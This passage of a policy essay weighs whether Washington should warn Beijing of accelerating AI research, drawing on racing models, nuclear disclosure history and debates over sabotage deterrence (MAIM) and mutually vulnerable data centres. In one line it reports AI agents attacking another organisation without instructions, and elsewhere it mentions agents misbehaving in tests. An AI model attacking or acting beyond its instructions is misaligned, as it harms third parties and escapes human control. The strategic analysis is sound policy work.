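On day 0 the American lead is six months, and it is hard to say whether Beijing would consider that narrow or wide. If the Chinese developer cannot copy the new pace, the lead widens, which might discourage Beijing from trying to catch up unless it is very hostile. If the developer can copy the pace, trying to catch up looks worthwhile. American officials could make matters worse by adding that automated research will soon put the leader permanently out of reach. Beijing would take this to mean that the race is highly decisive, and news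 of a narrow gap does the most harm in highly decisive races.

### How quickly each side can see the other

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms that can observe each other perfectly stop racing in every equilibrium, provided that each knows the other is rational. (In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.) The paper then adds a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and its rival's work continues to risk disaster. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. If news arrives faster, and some further conditions on profits and risk hold, the firms always stop. They stop later than they would under perfect observation, but the largest possible average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

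In the worked example, scaling adds 50% a year to a firm's profits, the rival's progress takes away 25% a year, the discount rate is 10%, and the hazard rate is 100% a year, so a pair of racing firms would last one year on average. Endless racing can sustain itself only if the average delay exceeds fifteen years. This is a very lenient condition for stopping, but it assumes each firm is certain that the other would stop if it did.

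A complete stop is also an extreme choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed of development, and a hazard arises only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Firms that race develop at full speed. Under pacing, the leader keeps level with safety while the follower catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research.

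Let *α* be the proportional gain from a firm's own progress and *β* the loss from its rival's, and suppose that the hazard is a constant *h* whenever capability is ahead of safety. If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. The harm from the hazard is then smaller than the firms' gain from speeding up together, so pacing would leave both worse off even if both kept to it. If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because the harm is greater than what a firm gains even by racing alone. Between these two values, both are equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do, although both would be better off pacing.

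For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so pacing is possible. If a warning also leads the firms to value progress more, raising *α* to 3, the boundaries become 1 and 1.5, and only racing is possible at a hazard of 0.9. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, so news that safety work is going well would make restraint easier.

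A notice probably does the most good in the middle range, where pacing suits both sides but each needs to believe the other will choose it. A public statement could help create that belief even without a treaty.

Hidden progress makes joint pacing harder to sustain. Developers have more advanced models in-house than the ones they sell, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag before a new capability becomes visible to the rival and begins to produce profits and risk. A firm that secretly races throughout the lag has a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. When the hazard is low, joint pacing is not an equilibrium, however short the lag. At intermediate hazards it is an equilibrium only if the lag does not exceed a maximum length, and at high hazards it is an equilibrium for any lag.

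If the time unit is a year and the discount rate is 300%, as in their illustrations, their formula puts that maximum at about seven months for the example with a hazard of 0.9 and about three months at a hazard of 0.75. The numbers depend heavily on those assumptions, but in the model a greater fear of disaster lets each side tolerate a longer delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators such as METR as one way to shorten the lag. A government could also shorten it by reporting internal progress before the companies release anything, but one notice would not be enough, since the rival would need to know about the next model too.

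### How far the rival trusts the sender

The lenient fifteen-year result no longer holds when trust is incomplete. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational and would stop if it learned the other firm had stopped. In every case, both firms would prefer a joint stop to the race.

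Fudenberg and Koh find that when news arrives with a delay, the outcome depends on which of three ranges trust falls in. At low trust, nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. At intermediate trust, rational firms stop at once in one equilibrium and race for ever in another. At high trust, stopping at once remains an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever has an upper limit. That limit falls with the square of the odds of trust, so doubling the odds cuts it to a quarter.

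Faster news may not help in all three zones and can make things worse, depending on how the firms stop. If both agree to stop at a set moment, without waiting to see what the other does, each is tempted to carry on until it sees that its rival has stopped. Faster news makes this cheating more tempting, because the cheat soon learns that it is safe to stop. If one firm instead stops first and hopes the other follows, faster news helps by shortening the time that the first firm is exposed.

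Their example, which uses the same profits and hazard as before and about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, shows what happens in between. If news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together at an agreed moment, though they may also race. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In this example, a government that cut its rival's average wait for news from three years to one would do harm, because the firms could no longer agree to stop together, but cutting it to three months would do good.

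Trust as low as 8% can be enough only because the hazard in the example is so extreme. Even with instant news, the formulas require a 5% chance that the rival is rational. If the hazard rate is 60% a year instead of 100%, the required chance rises to about 13%. So a warning that raises Beijing's estimate of the danger also reduces the trust Beijing needs. But if Beijing suspects the warning is a trick to slow it down, its trust will also fall.

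Clark concludes from the paper that companies need ways to share and verify information about the state of their AI development, and compares this with nuclear arms control. The model supports that conclusion if verification is quick. It gives less support to each side revealing a little more every year, because the intermediate stages may be the most dangerous.

### What changes when the players are states

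Fudenberg and Koh describe profit-maximising firms. They add in a footnote to each paper that the analysis may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but several things change in that case.

A firm in these models loses only its profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any wider social losses into account. Governments have to answer for their citizens' lives, so they should be more willing to hold back than the models suggest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

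On the other hand, a state has more to lose than a company by coming second, since it may fear domination by a hostile power and not just the loss of customers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that its model treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction by AI. States would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction, and this makes racing more tempting, especially when the chance of destruction looks small. A notice that described the danger as real but remote would therefore make racing more tempting.

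In the models, each side also has a single decision-maker. Washington would have to slow several companies that compete with one another as well as with China. In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues examine, adding teams raises the risk. A Chinese observer who saw one American company slow down could not conclude that the United States as a whole had slowed.

Equality is an even bigger assumption. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* start level, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a leader that slows down lets the follower catch up. If the American developer in the invented case slowed to half the pace of its Chinese competitor, its six-month lead would disappear in a year. Two firms might accept that for the sake of safety. An American government would find it very hard to accept, and Beijing would know this when judging whether the Americans really meant to slow down.

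### How Washington and Beijing have reacted to each other's progress

The clearest American reaction came after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model that anyone could download, and it came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. Technology shares fell, and the political response in Washington was competitive. A week after the release, President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have cut off much of the trade and research in AI between the two countries. In April the government began to require licences for exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, though it relented in July. None of these steps slowed American development.

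This fits the prediction that news of a narrower gap leads to racing, but it isn't a fair test of a warning's effect. DeepSeek launched a product without warning of any danger, so Washington learned only of its success. The administration was also already racing. It had revoked the previous president's order on AI safety on the day R1 came out, and appeared with OpenAI a day later as the company announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres.

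The evidence about Beijing is much thinner. The Chinese technology press quickly covered Anthropic's figures, but that shows only that the news reached China. The Chinese government agreed to the incident channel later that month, so the American disclosures did not prevent it from cooperating on AI, but the channel commits neither side to a slower pace. Any faster Chinese effort since then would be hard to attribute to the disclosures, because Chinese developers were trying to close the gap long before Anthropic published its figures. The disclosures also came from companies, which published them for investors, customers and regulators, so Beijing could not learn from them what the US government believed or intended to do.

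## What happened when nuclear powers told their rivals, or did not

American and British leaders faced a similar choice several times between 1944 and 1952, when they had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, and then the hydrogen bomb, before any treaty covered either. The Soviet Union was their ally against Germany until 1945, and many officials expected it to become their competitor afterwards. The leaders mostly kept quiet, so we can learn much more from the documents about their reasons than about what telling the Soviet Union would have achieved.

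### Bohr's proposal in 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government told him about the secret Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb. He argued for telling Moscow about the project in a memorandum to President Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, which he published in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

Bohr expected the American lead to be temporary, because physicists everywhere knew the principles. Once several countries could build the bomb, each would fear that the others were doing so in secret. The only protection would be to open factories and military preparations to outsiders, and no government would agree to that unless it got the same security in return. He therefore wanted the Americans and British to raise the subject while the Soviet Union was still an ally and the bomb was unfinished. In a second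 memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that a later approach might look like "an attempt at coercion".

Under Bohr's proposal, each government would only have to say in the first talks what its attitude would be if the possibilities that physicists already knew in outline came true. This would have been a form of consultation, and it would not have given away designs or any other secrets.

Churchill was obviously irritated when he heard Bohr on 16 May 1944, while Roosevelt was encouraging on 26 August, according to *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), an article in a Soviet physics journal that prints a letter from Bohr to Roosevelt. But the two leaders turned Bohr down when they met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September. In their aide-mémoire, which Churchill enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, they dismissed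 "the suggestion that the world should be informed". The full text, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), shows that they also ordered enquiries into Bohr to ensure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

Bohr had proposed talks among the wartime allies rather than informing the world. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) suggests how garbled the idea had become. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, believed that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that the British and Americans would keep by controlling the bomb themselves. That last idea is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Churchill would probably have refused Bohr's actual proposal too.

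Moscow had known about the project since 1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Stalin had approved a small bomb programme of his own by early 1943. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944, was a Soviet spy. The policy of silence therefore hid little about the project from Stalin, and he could see that his allies were keeping it from him.

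### The scientists' advice in June 1945

As the bomb neared completion, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report. The committee warned that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that first revealing it would start an arms race unless there was effective international control. It urged the United States to reveal the bomb with a demonstration in an uninhabited area rather than by using it on Japan.

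The committee also wrote, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes, that if the race was inevitable, the United States had every reason to delay it and increase its own head start. This is a serious argument for secrecy, because every competitor would learn from a successful demonstration that a bomb could work. Nobody had asked Stalin whether he would negotiate, so the committee's advice depended on something it did not know.

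Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, relied on a panel of four senior physicists. The panel thought that no demonstration would make Japan surrender. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it wanted the United States to inform its allies before using the bomb, and in June 1945 those allies included the Soviet Union. But neither group seriously considered the Franck committee's advice on international control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), and on 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed that the bomb should be used on Japan without warning.

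Three weeks earlier, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had raised a bolder idea with the committee, inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, objected that Stalin would ask to join the project as a partner if the Americans told him anything, even in general terms.

### Truman's remark at Potsdam

When Harry Truman became president in April 1945, he did not know about the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, according to OSTI, the US energy department's information office. Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Stimson had to advise him on what to say without knowing exactly what Roosevelt had agreed to.

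Stimson explained his advice to British officials on 4 July (Bundy and Makins, 1945, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*). He feared that relations between the allies would suffer if Truman said nothing and the bomb fell a few weeks later. Stimson suggested that, if the mood at Potsdam was frank, Truman might tell Stalin that the Americans were developing atomic fission for war and would soon try to use a weapon, and that if it succeeded, the powers would need to discuss how to handle it in the interests of peace. If Stalin pressed for details, Truman should decline to give them.

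Stimson became more cautious after seeing how the Soviet authorities ruled in Germany. In *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, he questioned whether any system of control could make it safe to share the discovery with a police state, and advised going slowly with disclosures if none could. Truman read the paper and said he agreed with it.

Truman later recalled mentioning "a new weapon of unusual destructive force" to Stalin on 24 July. No official record of the conversation survives. The State Department's *Editor's Note* collects accounts by Truman, Byrnes, Admiral Leahy and Churchill, none of which mentions atomic energy or any offer of talks. Stalin said he was glad to hear about the weapon and asked no questions. Leahy recalled that Truman thought Stalin had no idea what he had been told.

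Stalin had already been reading intelligence reports on the project for years. Marshal Zhukov recalled in his memoirs that Stalin discussed the remark with his foreign minister, Molotov, that evening and said they must tell the head of the Soviet programme to speed up. Zhukov was writing more than twenty years later and may have embellished his account. It is on record, however, that on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership put their own project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, with extraordinary powers to obtain labour and materials. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design closely modelled on the American one that Fuchs had described.

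Truman's remark told Stalin almost nothing new. The destruction of Hiroshima explains the August decree much better, because it proved that the bomb worked and that the Americans would use it. Truman also took Stalin's silence for ignorance, and an American official whose acceleration notice met polite indifference in Beijing could easily make the same mistake.

### Stimson's proposal in September 1945

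Seven weeks after Potsdam, Stimson changed his mind. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he wrote that demanding political change in Russia as a condition of cooperation would cause resentment and make agreement less likely. He expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within four to twenty years, but he cared less about the exact date than about whether the Russians would be willing partners when they got it. He warned that if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", they would deepen Soviet suspicion and spur a secret arms race.

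Stimson wanted the United States to consult the British and then make a direct offer to Moscow. The Americans would stop developing and making bombs if the Russians and British did the same. They would also lock away their existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use one unless all agreed. He admitted that the approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might help the Russians get the bomb a little sooner. Above all, he insisted that the offer should not go through an international conference, because he thought Moscow would not take a debate among small nations seriously.

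Patterson, Stimson's successor, pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson's plan kept the methods of making the weapon secret. But when the cabinet discussed the plan on 21 September, members talked mainly about sharing information on the bomb. In polls that month, about 70% of the public and more than 90% of the members of Congress who responded opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries, according to the official history from OSTI. Truman had told Stimson that "we must take Russia into our confidence", yet in October he named only Britain and Canada as partners for the first talks.

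Meanwhile, Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping that the American atomic monopoly would make the Russians more accommodating. Molotov asked whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket", and the conference achieved little. This brief attempt at silent pressure failed, but nobody tried Stimson's direct offer.

In November, the American, British and Canadian leaders proposed a United Nations commission to work out controls in stages, the multinational route that Stimson had advised against. The Americans published a detailed plan for control in spring 1946, and *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946) reported that the Soviet press had not mentioned it. Moscow opposed the version the United States presented to the UN that June. By then the Soviet crash programme had been running for ten months, so this response is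 weak evidence of how Stalin would have answered Bohr's question in 1944.

The Soviet test in 1949 came just under four years after Stimson's memorandum, slightly sooner than the minimum he had estimated. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Russians to need twenty years, which made secrecy look far more valuable than it was.

### The 1952 proposal to postpone the hydrogen bomb test

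Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the first atomic bombs. Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would pursue one, so Moscow knew about the American effort. Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen bombs since the 1940s, and their government ordered the development of one in February 1950. By 1952 the Americans had a promising new design and planned to test it on 1 November.

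In the spring of that year, Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed a five-member Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, among its members. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and McGeorge Bundy was its secretary. The panel urged Acheson to postpone the test and find out whether the Soviet Union would agree that neither side should conduct one.

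The members argued that an agreement not to test thermonuclear weapons would need little trust. A large thermonuclear explosion would spread debris that the other side could detect, so each government could check compliance without inspectors. The United States had a growing stock of ordinary atomic bombs to protect it in the meantime, and it could test fairly quickly if the Russians cheated. A test would prove to Moscow that such a weapon could work, and Soviet scientists might learn something from the fallout. The planned test date also troubled Bush because it fell three days before a presidential election, and he thought the next president should make so large a decision.

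The United States would have lost little by waiting. An American planning paper that the human rights group ICAAD put online describes an 80-ton device that was not a usable weapon. Even after a successful test, the military would have needed about 18 months to add thermonuclear weapons to its stockpile.

The proposal still failed. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, wanted officials to drop the idea at once. The United States was fighting in Korea, few in Washington expected Stalin to keep an agreement, and delay might have let the Russians build a hydrogen bomb first. The test fleet was already assembling in the Pacific. Truman would have preferred to hold the test after the election but did not order a delay. The device exploded on schedule with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, twice the yield in the planning paper.

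Officials then disagreed about whether to announce anything. The National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952) shows that the State Department accepted a draft announcement on 12 November, while Lovett thought any announcement unwise. A few days later the government acknowledged experiments in thermonuclear research but did not claim to have a bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true multi-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The 1953 design predated the American test, so that test did not start the Soviet effort, but it did remove the chance to stop both programmes before either had succeeded. The two governments did not pause testing together until 1958.

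### Whether candour could have changed Soviet conduct

McGeorge Bundy later argued in The New York Review of Books that the American and Soviet governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control, since neither asked the other whether there was an alternative to the hydrogen bomb. He could not show that Stalin would have agreed. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) similarly claims that the direct approach Stimson and Acheson favoured in 1945 might well have produced an agreement.

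The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin saw the bomb as a source of American power that he had to match, and that greater frankness from Roosevelt or Truman would not have stopped him wanting one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick, or as stupidity or weakness.

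Holloway has the stronger argument about the atomic bomb. Stalin had started his programme before Bohr approached Roosevelt, and after Hiroshima he had strong reasons to finish it. The 1952 case is less clear. A test ban would have required each side to give up the same thing, an untested bomb, and would not have depended on Stalin's word. He died in March 1953, so postponing the test by even a few months might have left the decision to his successors.

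Bohr had few illusions about Soviet secrecy, Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books, but he still thought it essential to consult Moscow very early. Even if Moscow had refused to cooperate, Washington would at least have learned something about Soviet intentions from an early conversation. The Americans would have given away little by talking, because Soviet spies had already learned of the bomb project.

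### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Manhattan Project belonged to the government, so Truman could have made the offer Stimson proposed, to stop work on the bomb, and kept it by giving an order. A president who made a similar offer about AI today would need new legal powers over the AI companies, or their consent, to keep it.

American leaders also had more time than those in the invented case, where the lead is six months. Thirteen months passed between Bohr's first memorandum and Hiroshima, and Stimson expected the monopoly to last at least four years. Under the staged plan of November 1945, countries would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, and would move on to practical information and inspection only if that went well. In the invented case, a Chinese developer could catch up before the first stage ended. The short lead favours an opening question like Bohr's,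 which a diplomat could ask in an afternoon.

Roosevelt and Churchill believed they were protecting a secret, and the Franck committee could argue that silence would delay the start of a race. Anthropic's figures are already public, so a government that kept quiet on day 0 would gain little of that delay. A government that only repeated the figures would tell Beijing about as little as Truman told Stalin.

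## Whether a warning invites theft, sabotage or attack

Truman's remark at Potsdam gave Stalin nothing he could use. A frank notice of AI acceleration would give Beijing more usable information, and Beijing might respond by trying to steal the American system or stop it, rather than by racing or holding back.

Theft is more likely than sabotage or attack because it is cheaper, easier to deny, and leaves the thief with something valuable. A notice would confirm that the American model is good at research, which would make a copy worth more. But a copy alone would not let China keep up. In the hypothetical case, the Chinese developer would catch up on the day it obtained the model's weights. To keep up after that, it would have to use the model for research at the same scale as the Americans, and if IFP's estimate is right, it has about a tenth of their compute.

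Theft also reduces the motive for sabotage, since a country that can copy the leader's models has less reason to fear falling far behind. If Washington secured its model weights perfectly and then announced that its lead was growing, Beijing would lose its quietest way of keeping up. Washington has good reasons to secure the weights anyway, but it should expect Beijing to consider other options, including sabotage.

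### Why a state that is falling behind might attack

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Sometimes they misjudge each other because each has an incentive to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem. A state that is gaining power can promise to treat its rival gently, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The rival may therefore fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from shifts in power that are large and rapid compared with the losses both sides avoid by keeping the peace.

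Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 100, of which 10 comes now and 90 later. If the rival attacks today, it has a 40% chance of taking everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting, so the rival expects to gain 30. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 5%. It could then expect to lose by fighting, so the leader could keep all of the 90. The most the leader can credibly offer is the 10 available now, so the rival attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave the rival 35 and the leader 65, since the leader expects only 50 from fighting, but the leader cannot commit to sharing the later 90.

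If the rival expects its later chance to be 35%, it will still be able to demand 21.5 of the future prize. Adding the present 10 gives 31.5, which makes waiting slightly better than attacking. A notice could make attacking worthwhile again by convincing the rival that its later chance is only 5%, or by helping it attack more effectively, so that its chance of success today rises above 41.5%.

Accurate information can prevent a war caused by misjudgement, but it does not solve a commitment problem and may reveal one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes this problem in AI, where a rival cannot rely on the leader's assurances about how it will use its advantage.

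### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Their essay defends an earlier paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that a great power would treat a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival kept control of it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the AI powers are already in it.

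Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with espionage to learn what to target. Next comes covert sabotage, which makes a project perform badly without revealing who was responsible. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then physical strikes, which they consider probably unnecessary. At the top, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

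For the threat to deter anyone, each side must be able to detect and disable a dangerous project, and know that the other side is willing to do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance, so that a state which discovers a cyberattack on a data centre does not mistake this limited act for the start of a war. They also suggest building large data centres away from cities, and using AI systems to carry out inspections without revealing secrets.

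This argument supports clear communication by the state that makes the threat, but it does not show that the state with the threatened project should announce its progress. A particular concern in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. An acceleration notice describes progress towards that point, and Beijing would have to judge from the notice how close the American developer was.

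The threat of sabotage might be enough to make countries restrain themselves, even if no one carried it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, considers a regime in which countries police themselves to avoid provoking each other. In such a regime, a government would have a reason to tell its rival that it had found and stopped a runaway project.

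### Whether the threat would work

Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals cannot see enough of each other's progress for deterrence by threat of sabotage (MAIM) to hold. Anthropic's case supports this objection, because a foreign agency that watched buildings and power lines would have missed the speed-up. An American notice would give Beijing some of the information it lacks and so make its threat of sabotage better informed. An advocate of MAIM might welcome that, but an American security official probably would not.

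Deterrence also needs a line that both sides can recognise. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives its author's own views, notes that deterrence assumes some level of progress can be monitored and interrupted early enough to prevent superintelligence. Nobody has identified such a level for AI acceleration, and Anthropic's case showed that even a written threshold may not settle when it was crossed. A government that threatened sabotage at a threshold might therefore act months before its rival believed it had crossed it.

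Wildeford doubts the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and the invented case shows one reason. In that case, the American developer has a six-month lead that grows by a month every month. If sabotage stopped its work for three months, the lead would fall to three months, but three months after work resumed it would be back at six. To hold the lead at six months, Beijing would have to keep the developer idle half the time. That would take repeated attacks, each risking retaliation, while other American companies kept working.

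In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney (2025) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviews the debate and breaks the argument into separate claims. Two of these are that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and that they will use force to prevent it. Chinese policymakers may not have this fear yet. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that they want to use AI throughout the economy and do not aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most work). If he is right, an American notice could create the fear that makes sabotage attractive.

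Even a frightened state may decide against an attack. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and sounded out Moscow about joint action in 1963, but the Soviet leaders weren't interested. Washington had the means to attack but judged that war with China would be worse than a Chinese bomb, and in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later.

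Soon after the MAIM paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, criticised the approach in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, partly for being unilateral and coercive. The nuclear comparison is weak here because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack because of research, so a crisis can begin before anyone has used force. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends, and that governments can turn this temptation into stable deterrence. Their point about motives is fair, but a badly informed government could still attack by mistake.

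Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) focuses on resilience, so that an attack on AI development would achieve less. In the worked example, a rival that expects its later chance of success to be 5% attacks today unless its present chance is below 20%, so moderate improvements in defence would not be enough. Persuading the rival that coming second will be bearable would help at least as much.

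### A deal that relies on threats to data centres

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed building threats of this kind into a treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as slowing the development of superintelligence so that the world is ready for it. In the project's *AI 2040*, American and Chinese leaders jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would require chip suppliers to sell only to licensed customers, and both would take part in the auditing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

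The plan restricts software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why this makes cheating so dangerous. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements driven by AI itself, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would run about 25 times faster than without the build-up, so one that would have lasted a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster and could take a single day.

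The proposed safeguard is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If either government caught the other cheating, it could destroy those data centres and withhold its permission.

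Forethought doubts that the injured side would detect cheating in time or destroy the cheat's data centres quickly enough, but it worries most that the injured side would choose not to act. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. The Americans would already be ahead by then, and might have copied their models elsewhere. The fear of retaliation that stops both sides from striking in nuclear deterrence would here stop the injured side from enforcing the deal. The losses would also extend far beyond data centres, because a cheat could rebuild unless its chip factories and robots were destroyed too. Forethought suggests that governments might eventually hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems.

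Automatic enforcement would make a false alarm more dangerous. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* warns that deliberately vulnerable data centres may invite a first strike or seizure, or be destroyed by mistake. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the AI 2040 plan describes the stalemate in detail but says almost nothing about how the two governments would make decisions together.

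That omission could discourage warnings. Suppose that under such a treaty a US agency found that an American company had secretly automated its research. If the US government told China, it would be admitting to a breach for which it could lose its data centres, so it would have a strong reason to deal with the company quietly. To encourage honest warnings, a treaty would have to treat a government that promptly reported a company's breach more leniently than one caught hiding it.

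### What a warning adds when the spies already know

Beijing may learn of the acceleration without being notified. Harris and Harris (2025) report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that leading American laboratories are exposed to both espionage and sabotage. Even if Chinese intelligence already knows about the doubled pace, official confirmation could still help Beijing, because spies collect fragments of uncertain quality and an official statement shows which of them are correct.

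Careless detail in a warning would add more risk. If an official, trying to be helpful, said that the developer would move its work to a much better protected site in March, Beijing would learn that sabotage is easier before then. A forecast that the next model will need no human supervision would also give Beijing a reason to act early, because delaying the project may be impossible once that model exists. Naming the site where the model trains would make an attack more likely to succeed.

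A notice can also calm a rival that feared something worse. Chinese spies might report the speed of the work accurately but be wrong about its purpose. Beijing could suppose that the Pentagon directs the project, or that AI already designs its successors unaided. If neither is true, a notice that says so would give Beijing a reason to wait. In the worked example, this raises the later chance from 5% to 35%. But the notice would have the opposite effect on a Chinese leadership that had paid little attention to the subject. American officials therefore need to find out what Beijing believes before they write the notice.

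The notice would also change how each side interprets accidents. Covert sabotage is meant to look like ordinary failure, and training runs often fail on their own. If an American run collapsed a week after the notice, the developer would suspect China. AI agents add to the confusion because they can attack without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

### What to leave out

The location of the data centre training the model is the easiest detail to omit, because Beijing does not need it to strengthen its defences or examine its own companies. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a map of them doesn't show which one trains the model. The warning can usually leave out the developer's name too. Beijing could guess it from a short list, but official confirmation would direct thieves to one company and penalise it for having let evaluators in.

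Leaving out the method weakens the warning more, because Chinese officials cannot fully check the claim or look for the same technique at home without knowing how the Americans sped up. Washington could instead describe the measurement, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes with only human supervision. A Chinese developer could calculate that figure for itself without learning how to raise it. American officials could also describe how the model's agents misbehaved in tests, so that Chinese defenders know what to look for, while keeping the model's design and weaknesses secret.

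Governments cannot avoid leaking some information once they go beyond a notice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for MIRI under which the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development. Verification is central to the agreement, and they acknowledged that it could expose sensitive information. A first message can carry much less risk. On day 0, Washington could tell Beijing that research at one American developer has probably doubled in speed within three months, give the range of uncertainty and the kind of measurement used, and state that people still supervise the work. It could promise to correct the estimate if it changes, without giving a date for the next model.

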